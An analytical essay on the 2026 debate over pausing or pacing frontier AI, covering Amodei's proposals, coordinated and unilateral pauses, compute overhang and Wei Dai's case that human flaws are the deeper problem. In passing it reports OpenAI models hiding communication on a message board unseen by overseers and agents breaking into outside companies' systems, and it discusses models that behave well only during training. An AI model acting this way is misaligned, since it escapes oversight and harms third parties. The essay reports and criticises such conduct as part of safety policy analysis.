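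The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Amodei more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, and he thinks even that is optimistic. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car.

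Häggström particularly objects to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do the same. Amodei is concerned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With four models a year, 14-day waits could delay Anthropic by up to 56 days and 90-day waits by nearly a year, so a company that adopted the longer wait alone would soon fall behind. Häggström does not accept this excuse, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. He supports SURA ("Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness"), which Alexander argues against.

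A two-week wait could still be useful if people used it to look for faults before a model began to shape its successors. But OpenAI took months to discover the message board its models had been using, so a two-week inspection might easily miss something similar. The wait also begins only after training has finished, and it would not have kept OpenAI's models out of the hacking test.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and protect their weights from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial". In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse,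 but it can still use those models in its own research.

The change in staffing may matter more. Constantin reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are now following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Pacing is supposed to let safety work catch up, and moving these people helps by slowing capabilities work and speeding up safety work.

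### Who would set the pace

Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the September essay. Altman also promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access, in a reply quoted in Manton Reece's blog post *Pacing the frontier*. The main dissenter was Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI called for guardrails again after the November essay.

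Meanwhile, the companies were still speeding up. The day before Amodei published his second essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, doubts that the companies should be in charge of pacing AI development. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because they are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power. Amodei's November proposals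 partly answer this objection, since they would give evaluators a legal right to enter and let the government block a model, but Congress would have to pass them.

The White House has chosen self-regulation. On 29 September, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite the name, it concerns AI in general, for which "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the signatories endorsed:

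- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

None of these layers limits how fast a company can develop AI. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That is partly true, but an annual auditor would fit the description as well as a team with employee-like access. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the accord creates no legal duties. Several of the practices were already in place at the companies,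 as Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, and OpenAI's controls had failed to contain its models in July.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Tom Wheeler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that companies can still decide how much oversight they get. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026).

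## The case against pausing

Many people oppose a pause because they doubt that AI is dangerous. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, suggests that they ask what they would think of restraint if they came to believe AI was dangerous. Other opponents accept that AI is dangerous but think a pause would increase the danger. They worry that during a pause, researchers might have too little to learn from and less careful developers might take the lead, and that progress might come in a rush when the pause ended.

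### Learning from real systems

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of useful feedback. On this argument, nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so engineers watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. Alignment researchers rely on the same feedback loop, and they need a system to work on. If governments had frozen AI at the level of GPT-4, researchers could have tested their ideas only on GPT-4 and weaker models. Belrose thought people could already align GPT-4 pretty well, so more tests on it would have taught them little about the stronger systems that worried them.

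She pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They worked mostly on theory, and she thought little of it had turned out to be useful. She also doubted that governments could stop capabilities research and leave alignment research alone. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, made them both better behaved and much more useful. Officials would have to decide which safety experiments might also advance capabilities, and researchers would have to wait for permission.

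Belrose was optimistic about the feedback loop because developers can read and change every number in a model. Gradient descent, the standard training method, nudges each number in whichever direction improves the model's score. She argued that if a model were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would almost surely make the plan less likely. This is the weakest step in her argument, because gradient descent weakens whatever lowers the score, and a model that behaves well only during training can score as highly as an honest one. If cheating raises the score, training makes it more likely.

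The rest of the argument depends on when the pause starts. GPT-4 is now nearly four years old, and a pause that began today would leave researchers with far stronger models and plenty to study, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs. Belrose said that people can already align GPT-4 pretty well, which nobody could say of those agents.

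A feedback loop also takes time. OpenAI took months to discover the message board its models had been using. If a company trains a new model every three months but takes longer than that to notice what the last one was doing, it is building on faults it hasn't found. In that situation, researchers need more time rather than more models, and a pause would help them.

Belrose's argument is stronger against a long pause. Each generation of models may fail in ways that the previous one couldn't, and researchers will eventually have learned most of what they can from today's models. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes that regulators approve some larger training runs for research during the pause, as long as safety can be assured. But researchers want the larger model partly because they don't know whether their methods will work on it. Regulators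 could get round this by approving small steps, since a method that works on one model will probably work on a slightly stronger one, but this would be more like pacing development than halting it.

Some people would rather wait to pause until AI can do much of the alignment research itself, when each month of pausing might achieve perhaps ten times as much as it would now. They assume that humanity gets only one pause. But an early pause could make a later one easier, because governments would already have inspectors and a precedent.

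### The jump at the end

Compute overhang, the stored-up progress that companies could use all at once after a pause, grows with the length of the pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that rate continued, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a 20-year pause. Belrose used these figures in 2023. PauseAI quotes them and calls overhang a serious concern.

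Algorithms could build up faster than chips. At the rate that Scher and colleagues estimate, the same chips achieve three times as much each year. Suppose governments stop all large training runs for three years but let other work continue:

- Chips improve by a factor of 2^(3/2.5), or about 2.3.
- Algorithms improve by a factor of 3^3, or 27.
- Together they improve by a factor of about 62.

Without the halt, companies would have made the same gain at about fourfold a year and could have looked for faults in each new model along the way. After the halt, they could make it in a single training run. What governments stop makes a large difference:

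| What governments stop for three years | Gain that companies can use at the end |
|---|---|
| Large training runs | 62 times |
| Large training runs and chip research | 27 times |
| Large training runs and algorithm research | 2.3 times |
| All three | None |

The figure for algorithms is probably too high for a real halt, because researchers often have to try a new method at full scale to learn whether it works. But AI now does much of the research, and it could continue that work during a pause that covered only training. A 62-fold gain in computing also doesn't make a model 62 times as capable, and Belrose noted that the returns diminish fairly sharply. She still considered even a moderate jump much riskier than steady progress, because researchers can use well-tested models from one generation to help align the next, and a jump skips the generations in between.

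The MIRI draft avoids most of the problem by restricting research on both chips and algorithms. PauseAI also supports pausing both, though it admits algorithms are harder to police. Under a fixed cap on training compute, companies would use better algorithms as they found them, so only the gains from chips would build up unused. Even under a complete ban on training, existing models would improve somewhat, because cheaper chips would let them run longer on each task.

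Governments could also lift the limits gradually. After the three-year halt in the example, they might let companies increase their effective computing eightfold each year, while chips and algorithms went on improving fourfold. The gap would halve every year, so companies would take about six years to catch up. Computing would not jump suddenly, but it would double three times a year instead of twice. Governments could avoid this faster growth by allowing only a fourfold increase, but they would have to keep the limit in force indefinitely. Belrose doubted that they would stick to any careful schedule, especially if countries outside the pause were catching up.

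PauseAI's main reply is that nobody should end a pause until people know how to build safe AI, including AI trained on the better chips. That would remove most of the danger, provided researchers understood why their methods worked. If they knew only that the methods had worked on pre-pause models, they would be relying on them at 62 times the scale of those models.

*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* lists and disputes the arguments of Leicht, a critic of pausing. Leicht argues that the present situation is better than average because overhang is fairly small, several companies are competing, and liberal democracies control the supply of chips. Leicht thinks a pause would trade this situation for a random one. But the result needn't be random, because governments could keep their controls on chips, leave the same companies in business, and prevent most of the overhang by pausing research too.

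### Why nobody wants to stop first

A simpler argument, about competition, is that whoever stops loses the lead to someone who doesn't. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), Anthropic warned in June 2026 that if one company slowed down alone, less cautious ones might carry on and make everyone less safe.

Leading American AI companies are only months apart, and their lead over China is not much longer. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimated a roughly similar lead of six months in 2025, though nobody can measure the gap precisely.

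None of this counts against a pause that everyone joins, although opponents often argue as if it did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary supporter keeps explaining that the United States and China would both stop training new models, and the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. China might refuse to join or might cheat, but those are different objections.

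Axios described the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two companies each choose whether to stop or race. The table shows one company's score for each outcome, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stops** | 3 | 0 |
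| **Company races** | 4 | 1 |

The company scores one point more by racing than by pausing, whatever the rival does. The rival's scores are the same, so both companies race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

The dilemma depends on the payoff of 4, which assumes that winning the race is desirable. A company that expected to lose control of what it built might score that outcome at only 2. It would then want to stop if its rival stopped and race if its rival raced. If q is the chance that the rival stops, stopping is worth 3q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so the company should stop if q is more than one half. Its main problem is then trust, which it can help build, for example by stopping first and in public.

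It isn't clear which version the companies are in. Altman seems to take the danger seriously, since he said the July break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", but his company also stands to make a great deal of money by winning.

### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In *Against SURA*, Alexander uses "Plan A" for every attempt to get a global pause, which is broader than the AI Futures Project's use of the name, and "Plan C" for what to do if those attempts fail. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest careless company lasted. They would spend that time on alignment research, using models on the brink of superintelligence. Just before the careless company caught up, they would release a superintelligence that they hoped was aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous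 but can't think of much that would be better without a global pause.

Supporters of SURA, as he describes them, make three demands:

- A careful company should stop even if it expects its rivals to carry on.
- Careful employees should resign, including those who work on alignment.
- A careful country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries don't.

Alexander objects that these demands could ruin Plan C without making Plan A much more likely. A global pause needs an informed public, politicians who understand the danger and ways to check that everyone has stopped. Plan C needs careful companies with long leads and good alignment teams. If the careful companies stop and no global pause follows, the careless ones will build superintelligence, and many of the people who might have made it safer will have resigned.

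Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks Alexander's best point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so people need a second plan. But he disagrees with Alexander about what follows, arguing that resignations and public warnings could help with both plans. He also expects, though he isn't sure, that the more reasonable kinds of unilateral stopping would help even Plan C.

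Plan C also needs a lead that is long enough to be useful. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) says that Anthropic is already following something like this plan and will probably have less than a month of lead to use. The time available depends heavily on which companies join. If every leading American company took part, their joint lead over China might be 6–12 months, but if one refused, the others would have only their lead over that company.

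### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, replied on 3 November in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026). He says that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea of a unilateral pause and admitted it deep in his own post. Irving wants one frontier company to pause first and see whether the others follow. The company would stop either its frontier training runs alone or its small-scale capabilities research as well, and it would start training again if its pause didn't lead others to pause.

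The company would not have to dismiss its capabilities researchers. They would move to alignment or product work, which would presumably keep money coming in and stop rivals from hiring them. The company could also define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, without first negotiating a definition that suited everyone. Later it could work with other companies and governments on a stricter version that they could all use.

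To see how much the condition matters, suppose a careful company is four months ahead of a less careful one. These figures are invented:

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The careful company keeps going and spends its four-month lead on safety at the end | 20% |
| It stops for good and its rival carries on | 50% |
| It pauses for two months, its rival carries on, and it resumes with a two-month lead | 25% |
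| Both companies stop | 5% |

Let q be the chance that the rival joins the pause. If the careful company stops for good, the overall risk is 5q + 50(1 − q) per cent, which is below 20% only if q is more than two-thirds. If it pauses for two months and then decides whether to resume, the risk is 5q + 25(1 − q) per cent, and q only has to be above one quarter. Alexander's argument therefore works well against the permanent stop but much less well against the two-month pause.

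The rival also has more reason to join a conditional pause. Carrying on would let it take the lead permanently if the careful company had stopped for good, but would gain it much less if that company were coming back in two months.

Alexander supports a mutual pause among careful companies, so he and Irving are closer than their titles suggest, but they differ over which kind of pause is easier to get. A promise to stop together seems no harder to obtain than a decision to stop alone, since a company that would stop alone would surely also stop if its rivals did. Irving says this oversimplifies the game theory, because a company that makes a conditional promise has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond. For example, it may be unclear whether a rival that announces a pause but keeps running small experiments has paused. Companies don't usually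 act on that kind of evidence, and they don't need it to stop their own training.

His own plan doesn't avoid the problem, because the company still has to decide whether its rivals have done enough for it to stay paused, but it makes that decision after it has stopped. If companies tend to keep doing what they're already doing when the evidence is unclear, those that wait for a mutual agreement will probably keep racing, and one that has already paused will probably stay paused for a while. Investors would press it to start again.

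*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* similarly argues that Anthropic's June warning ignores many of the effects that a unilateral pause would have on other people. There is little evidence yet of how large those effects would be. OpenAI still released Astra in September after its July pause, which suggests that a company can pause briefly without losing its place at the frontier. But neither OpenAI, during that pause, nor Anthropic, when it delayed its next model, said it would stay paused if its rivals joined, so neither has tested Irving's plan.

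### Whether careful companies should race at all

Some critics object to Plan C on moral grounds. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, asks people to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because anyone who believes that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys can use it to justify building AI faster. A company that wants to dominate the world would also follow much the same steps.

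*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's answer that he would prefer a global pause or, failing that, a pause among the careful companies. But when bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He hates war, but wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to do so while its enemies kept theirs.

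Pace thinks those comparisons leave out what is special about AI. He imagines drug cartels that are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government. A group of citizens also arms itself, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, would reward the citizens or arrest them too.

The two sets of comparisons differ in how much safer the careful side is. A careful company might endanger all of humanity by building superintelligence, while Ukraine's army poses no such danger by defending Ukraine. With the invented figures above, the careful company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival has a 50% chance, so it matters a lot who wins. If the careful company's figure were 45%, there would be little reason to help it win, and even a permanent stop would be worthwhile if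 the chance of the rival joining were greater than one in nine.

### Coordinated pausing

If companies all agreed in advance when to stop, they would not have to guess how their rivals would respond. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes such an agreement. Under it, each developer tests its frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and tells the other developers, either directly or through an auditor. Everyone then stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use and holds back related research papers. The developer whose model failed contains it, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Companies resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

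The scheme deals with the prisoner's dilemma by having every company stop when one finds a danger. It should also be less disruptive than a general moratorium, since nothing stops until then. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey in which 93% of 51 experts agreed that AGI laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They also advise companies to plan for interruptions, for example by lining up other work for idle computers and not promising release dates.

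They describe four versions of a pause. Developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a joint agreement, or all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any model failed its tests. In the fourth, the law would require both the tests and the pause. The voluntary version relies on goodwill, which is in short supply, and an agreement between rivals to stop work might break competition law. A shared auditor could reduce that legal risk because the companies would not have to deal with each other directly.

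The hardest part is deciding what counts as a failure. If the threshold is too low, companies will keep stopping for no good reason, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. Alaga and Schuett don't specify the threshold or which models count as "similar". Both would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity risks as "critical". With a shared threshold at that level, rivals with similar models would have had to stop too. The scheme also requires its members to keep their frontier models closed, because nobody can restrict access to a model once its developer has published the weights.

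### When a country stops alone

A pause by the United States alone would raise the same problem on a larger scale. Belrose predicted in 2023 that companies would avoid a national pause by renting computers abroad, and that the least careful researchers would work for foreign laboratories, perhaps remotely. Other governments would invest heavily to catch up. American politicians would then face pressure to end the pause quickly, which would make a sudden jump more likely.

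Leicht also expects that a pause would in practice be unilateral and lack important measures such as export controls, which would make it worse than no pause. Even PauseAI warns that a political compromise might produce a national pause that lets "potentially worse actors" reach AGI first.

A country can make its pause conditional too, as Lifland proposes for the United States. The main drawback is that an early pause uses up time the country might need later, when its models are more dangerous.

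How much of the American lead a pause would use up depends on how fast Chinese companies move during it. If they kept to their usual speed, a two-month pause would use up between a sixth and a third of a lead of 6–12 months, and a one-year pause would use up all of it. If they moved at half that speed because they had no new American models to learn from, they would need a year to close a six-month gap.

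## The objection that human fallibility is the problem

Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, doesn't accept the usual standard for a successful pause. People on both sides of the debate mostly agree that a pause would work if it gave researchers time to learn how to build AI that reliably did what its makers intended. In his short essay, posted on 24 July, Dai asks supporters of a pause "until when, and for what purpose?" He expects them to answer that it would make AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that "humans aren't safe", whether as builders of powerful AI, as its overseers or as its alignment target. He calls the long and uncertain work of repairing human flaws the Long Self-Correction, and wants it to come first.

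### Builders, overseers and alignment targets

Builders decide what to train, how to train it and when it is ready. With better monitoring, OpenAI's builders might have found the message board their models were sharing. But builders also make decisions that no monitoring system can check, such as whether to race a rival or whether it matters how they treat a model.

*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019) and the discussion beneath it describe how even a well-behaved AI could undermine its overseers. Suppose an AI asks its overseer whenever it is unsure what to do. If the world is changing quickly, it will have to ask about many things nobody has thought about before, and some of those questions may change what the overseer values. The AI could avoid the harmful questions only if it already knew which changes in a person's values were harmful, and that is one of the things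 it would need to ask.

Even if the builders and overseers make no mistakes, the alignment target itself can be wrong, and the AI will then faithfully pursue the wrong thing. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, one commenter points out that if past civilisations had permanently locked in their values, they would probably have included the duty of wives to obey their husbands. An AI that enforced that duty would have been perfectly aligned with its builders. Dai disagrees with most supporters of a pause on this point. Alignment research can make builders and overseers more reliable, but it also makes a bad target more dangerous.

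### The eight flaws

Dai lists eight flaws that he thinks would be hard to fix even with AI assistance or higher intelligence. Three concern philosophy. People have no workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy in general, and don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to get better at it.

He names three families of moral theory and says all have serious problems. He doesn't describe the problems, but philosophers know them well. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, so it can justify terrible things if the expected benefits are large enough. Deontology judges them by rules and duties, and has problems when two duties conflict or when keeping a rule would cause a disaster. Virtue ethics judges them by what a person of good character would do, which is little help in a situation no such person has faced.

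Dai cares about metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress, because it might show people how to settle such questions. Mathematicians can check a disputed proof line by line or by computer, but philosophers who have read the same books can reach opposite conclusions and have no agreed way to find out who is right.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who sympathises with Dai, isn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful statement. The claim doesn't specify who or what humans are being compared with. It is easier to defend if it means that people get better at technology much faster than they get better at deciding what to use it for.

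Two more flaws are forms of overconfidence. People don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and strategy, and they put too much faith in partial solutions. Dai's examples of the first flaw are FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, and the early years of MIRI. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had presented his business as a way to earn money for good causes. MIRI once hoped to build a friendly superintelligence itself, but now wants a worldwide halt.

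FTX is a poor example. One commenter attributes its collapse to fraud and bad incentives rather than bad philosophy, and another notes that it would not have happened if Bankman-Fried had followed the ordinary rules. MIRI is a better example because its founders were sincere and clever but still had to reverse their strategy. Dai thinks people trust some partial solutions too much, including aligning AI with human wishes or a favourite moral theory, helping the right people win the race, and building only AI that gives advice or explanations and doesn't act.

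The next pair concerns status. Dai thinks that in practice morality is largely a status game, and that most of its players look down on careful philosophy and strategy. People also want things like power and rank, which they can have only at someone else's expense, so AI can't satisfy everyone even if it cures all their diseases. He complains that people who discuss how to make the future go well hardly ever mention this.

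A commenter mentioned Rutger Bregman's School for Moral Ambition, which presents doing good as a high-status career to students who might otherwise go into consulting or finance. Dai replied that he wanted people to analyse how status and altruism interact, as well as use status to promote altruism. He also conceded that talking openly about status may make people care about it more.

The remaining flaw is that people are easy to manipulate. Flattery, infatuation, hero worship, spirituality and plausible philosophical arguments can all mislead them. Dai's examples of such arguments are Ayn Rand's Objectivism and Marxist dialectical materialism. People can also mislead themselves in these ways.

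Some of these flaws may be useful. A critic in the discussion compares the status game to Chesterton's fence, which nobody should remove before learning why it was built. Status motivates people, and a culture that gave its highest status to those who reflected on its values might not get much else done. People also defer to institutions partly regardless of how good their work is, and without that habit the institutions might collapse. These possible benefits are a good reason to go slowly, which Dai already wants to do.

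The same critic thinks the real bottleneck is that people are bad at large-scale coordination, a problem Dai sets aside in brackets. Governments that can't coordinate can't contain dangerous technology or protect a Long Self-Correction. Even if Dai is right about what humanity must eventually fix, it would have to get much better at coordination first.

### From unsafe humans to hidden problems

Dai had been working towards this position for years. In 2018 he argued in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* that AI researchers should not start by assuming that people are safe. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or are designed to fool them, and Dai saw no reason why human values wouldn't fail in similar ways. Even an aligned AI might corrupt those values by accident, for example by giving people choices they had never faced, and other people's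 AI might corrupt them deliberately.

He gave an example of how aligned AI could make the world worse. In a world without nuclear weapons, someone builds an AI that is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. Every country would prefer that nobody had such weapons. But if several countries have the AI, and it does what its users ask, they will probably get the weapons long before they become any wiser.

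At the time, Dai also thought AI might help. Its designers could base its goals on idealised people, such as simulated people who lived in a safe, familiar place and met new ideas only when they were ready. Meanwhile, the AI would learn from real people, but it could later discard what it had learned if those people turned out to be corrupt.

By 2019 he knew of five ways in which AI might go well despite the difficulty of philosophy:

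1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program the answers into AI.
2. They solve metaphilosophy, and AI works out the answers.
3. AI learns philosophical reasoning from people, or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI arrives but before people settle space, and humanity spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy.
5. AI stays under its users' control, and enough users care about philosophy to bring about a mostly good future.

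Dai thought something would probably go wrong with each of them, because of competition, poor coordination and human failings. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was most optimistic about the fifth. He expected careful overseers to think about how their values might drift and to tell the AI to guard against it. Dai answered that if companies competed for customers, AI would have to satisfy careless customers too. If overseers could overrule the customers, he thought that much power might corrupt them.

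Another commenter suggested that people might need only enough philosophy for a pretty good future, rather than the best possible one. Dai agreed there was a significant chance of getting lucky this way, but didn't want to rely on it.

In 2021 he worried that alignment researchers thought everyone was like them, unsure about morality and eager to reason about it. Drawing on *The Status Game*, a book by the journalist Will Storr, he argued that most people get their morals from whichever group they want to impress. Part of him was more afraid of many futures in which researchers had solved alignment than of one in which AI wiped out life.

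A critic replied that aligned AI could at least give each person a private utopia. Dai asked what would stop people from filling theirs with simulated enemies to punish or inferiors to dominate. The critic would have banned copies of real people made without their consent, but accepted that some utopias would contain invented inferiors. The critic still much preferred this to extinction, and most people probably would too. But in accepting it, the critic conceded that solving alignment would leave some serious moral problems unsolved.

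*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, November 2025) divides safety problems by whether leaders can see them. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI with an obvious unsolved problem, but may well release one whose problems they don't understand. Suppose researchers need three years to solve the obvious problems and five to solve the hidden ones. A company that releases its AI once the obvious ones are solved will release it two years too early, or three years too early if extra researchers solve the obvious ones in two years. Dai concludes that solving obvious problems can do harm, and that the most useful work is to make hidden ones obvious.

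Dai's argument assumes that leaders stop for problems they can see, but they often don't. A commenter recalled that about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving xAI's chatbot Grok, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. If leaders ignore even obvious problems, solving those problems won't bring the release forward by much, so Dai has less reason to worry about that work. But there is then more reason for someone outside the company to set limits.

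In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, he suggested that decision-makers should assume there are important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. A government that took this advice would not end a pause merely because researchers had solved every problem on its list.

### The Long Reflection

The name "Long Self-Correction" echoes the Long Reflection, an idea from Ord and fellow philosopher William MacAskill. Under their proposal, humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take a long time to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy.

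Dai objects that the name makes lack of time sound like people's main problem and suggests that aligned AI could do the thinking for them. If people reason badly or from bad motives, another thousand years of reasoning may take them further from the truth.

In a friendly reply under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing, with Dai's list showing how people would have to change during the reflection. He confirms that he always meant the reflection to come before superintelligence. In the meantime, people would develop narrower, safer tools, with Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematical software Mathematica as models. He would ideally allow thousands of years, and at most millions, after which humanity would start to lose an appreciable share of what it could achieve in the universe.

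The economist Robin Hanson has criticised the Long Reflection, but Ord thinks he is attacking a straw man. Ord says that he and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies, and would adopt those whose risks turned out to be low or unavoidable. They would not ban every new technology until people had proved it safe or finished reflecting. This proposal is milder, but for thousands of years someone would still have to decide which technologies count as radical.

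Ord and Dai disagree about what should come first. Ord wants people to "put out the current fires" before they settle down to reflect. Dai doesn't believe humanity can be secure until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people might drift into a dead end or get overconfident and stop reflecting too early. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. He is also wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, since philosophers have managed without one for three thousand years and a bad structure could itself become a trap.

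A more basic objection is that reflection may not lead people to any one conclusion. One commenter noted that what people conclude depends on what they read and in what order, so slightly different versions of the same process could reach violently opposed conclusions. They imagined a teenager who sincerely wants to be a doctor, trains for more than ten years and hates the job within a month. If people made a similar mistake about what is best and used superintelligence to fill the universe with it, they might not survive to regret it.

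Others in the discussion doubted that people have "true values" to discover. On their view, people make up new values when they meet new situations, and there may be several legitimate ways to do it. If so, the word "correction" is misleading, because there is no right answer to move towards. People could still try to avoid changes they recognise as bad, such as joining a cult, which is a more modest aim than Dai's and easier to agree on.

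### Testing the argument

Dai's essay is too short to set out a formal argument, but it seems to need five premises:

1. People will have to build powerful AI, oversee it and decide what it aims at.
2. They are too flawed to do these jobs safely.
3. Their mistakes could do permanent harm.
4. Neither alignment research nor help from AI will remove the flaws in time.
5. People might remove the flaws themselves, if they had long enough and nothing permanently derailed their progress.

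If all five are true, people should put off building powerful AI until they have corrected themselves. The first four alone would support a permanent ban just as well.

AI does not necessarily inherit the flaws of the people who make it, which weakens the first premise. Programmers have written chess programs that can easily beat them. But nobody can score a moral theory by wins and losses, as they can a chess program. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally impossible to verify, but still thinks it reasonably likely that AI can do good philosophy.

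The AI researcher known as davidad is more hopeful. He expects good AI systems to converge on the same idea of good and work together against rogue ones, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. If he is right, human values wouldn't need to be a good alignment target, because well-made AI would find a better one on its own. But flawed people would still have to decide whether to trust it. Developers who reject any moral conclusion that strikes them as weird may train AI to share their own mediocre views, according to an interview from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

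Dai supports the second premise with many examples of bad human judgement, though the experiments on oversight are better evidence than his anecdotes. A critic of his 2018 posts argued that he had misidentified the danger, since reflection often leads people astray and instinct stops them. For example, someone with a grand theory of society may conclude that it is right to kill a whole class of people, while their gut tells them it's wrong.

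Dai replied that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and can't be trusted outside it. He imagined a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. We can't tell by instinct whether it would be wrong to switch the game off, and leaving it on isn't automatically safe, because it uses resources that might do more good elsewhere. He later accepted that instinct and reflection could check each other.

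That exchange supports a pause more than either of them seems to have noticed. Instinct is more reliable for recognizing familiar atrocities than for making decisions about artificial minds. A pause would hold back the technologies that create these unfamiliar choices, and so keep people in the kind of world where their instincts still work.

The third premise is true of some decisions but not most. Governments can repeal a bad law, and a company can withdraw a faulty model. A superintelligence that enforced one set of values everywhere could not be reversed in this way, and Dai's argument is really about steps of that kind.

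Much of the dispute over the fourth premise concerns enhancement and AI advice. Dai's most general reason for doubt is that companies will probably invest more in making AI good at technology than in making it good at philosophy, because technology earns them more. But Shah thought in 2019 that people were only just capable of philosophy, which might leave AI more room to improve on them there than in technology. Both said they were quite uncertain. In Forethought's June 2026 interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of frontier AI would inevitably lag behind its abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

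The fifth premise is Dai's main hope, and he offers little support for it. He observes that humanity has "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. He hopes the progress will continue if people preserve the conditions that made it possible and give nobody the power to stop it permanently.

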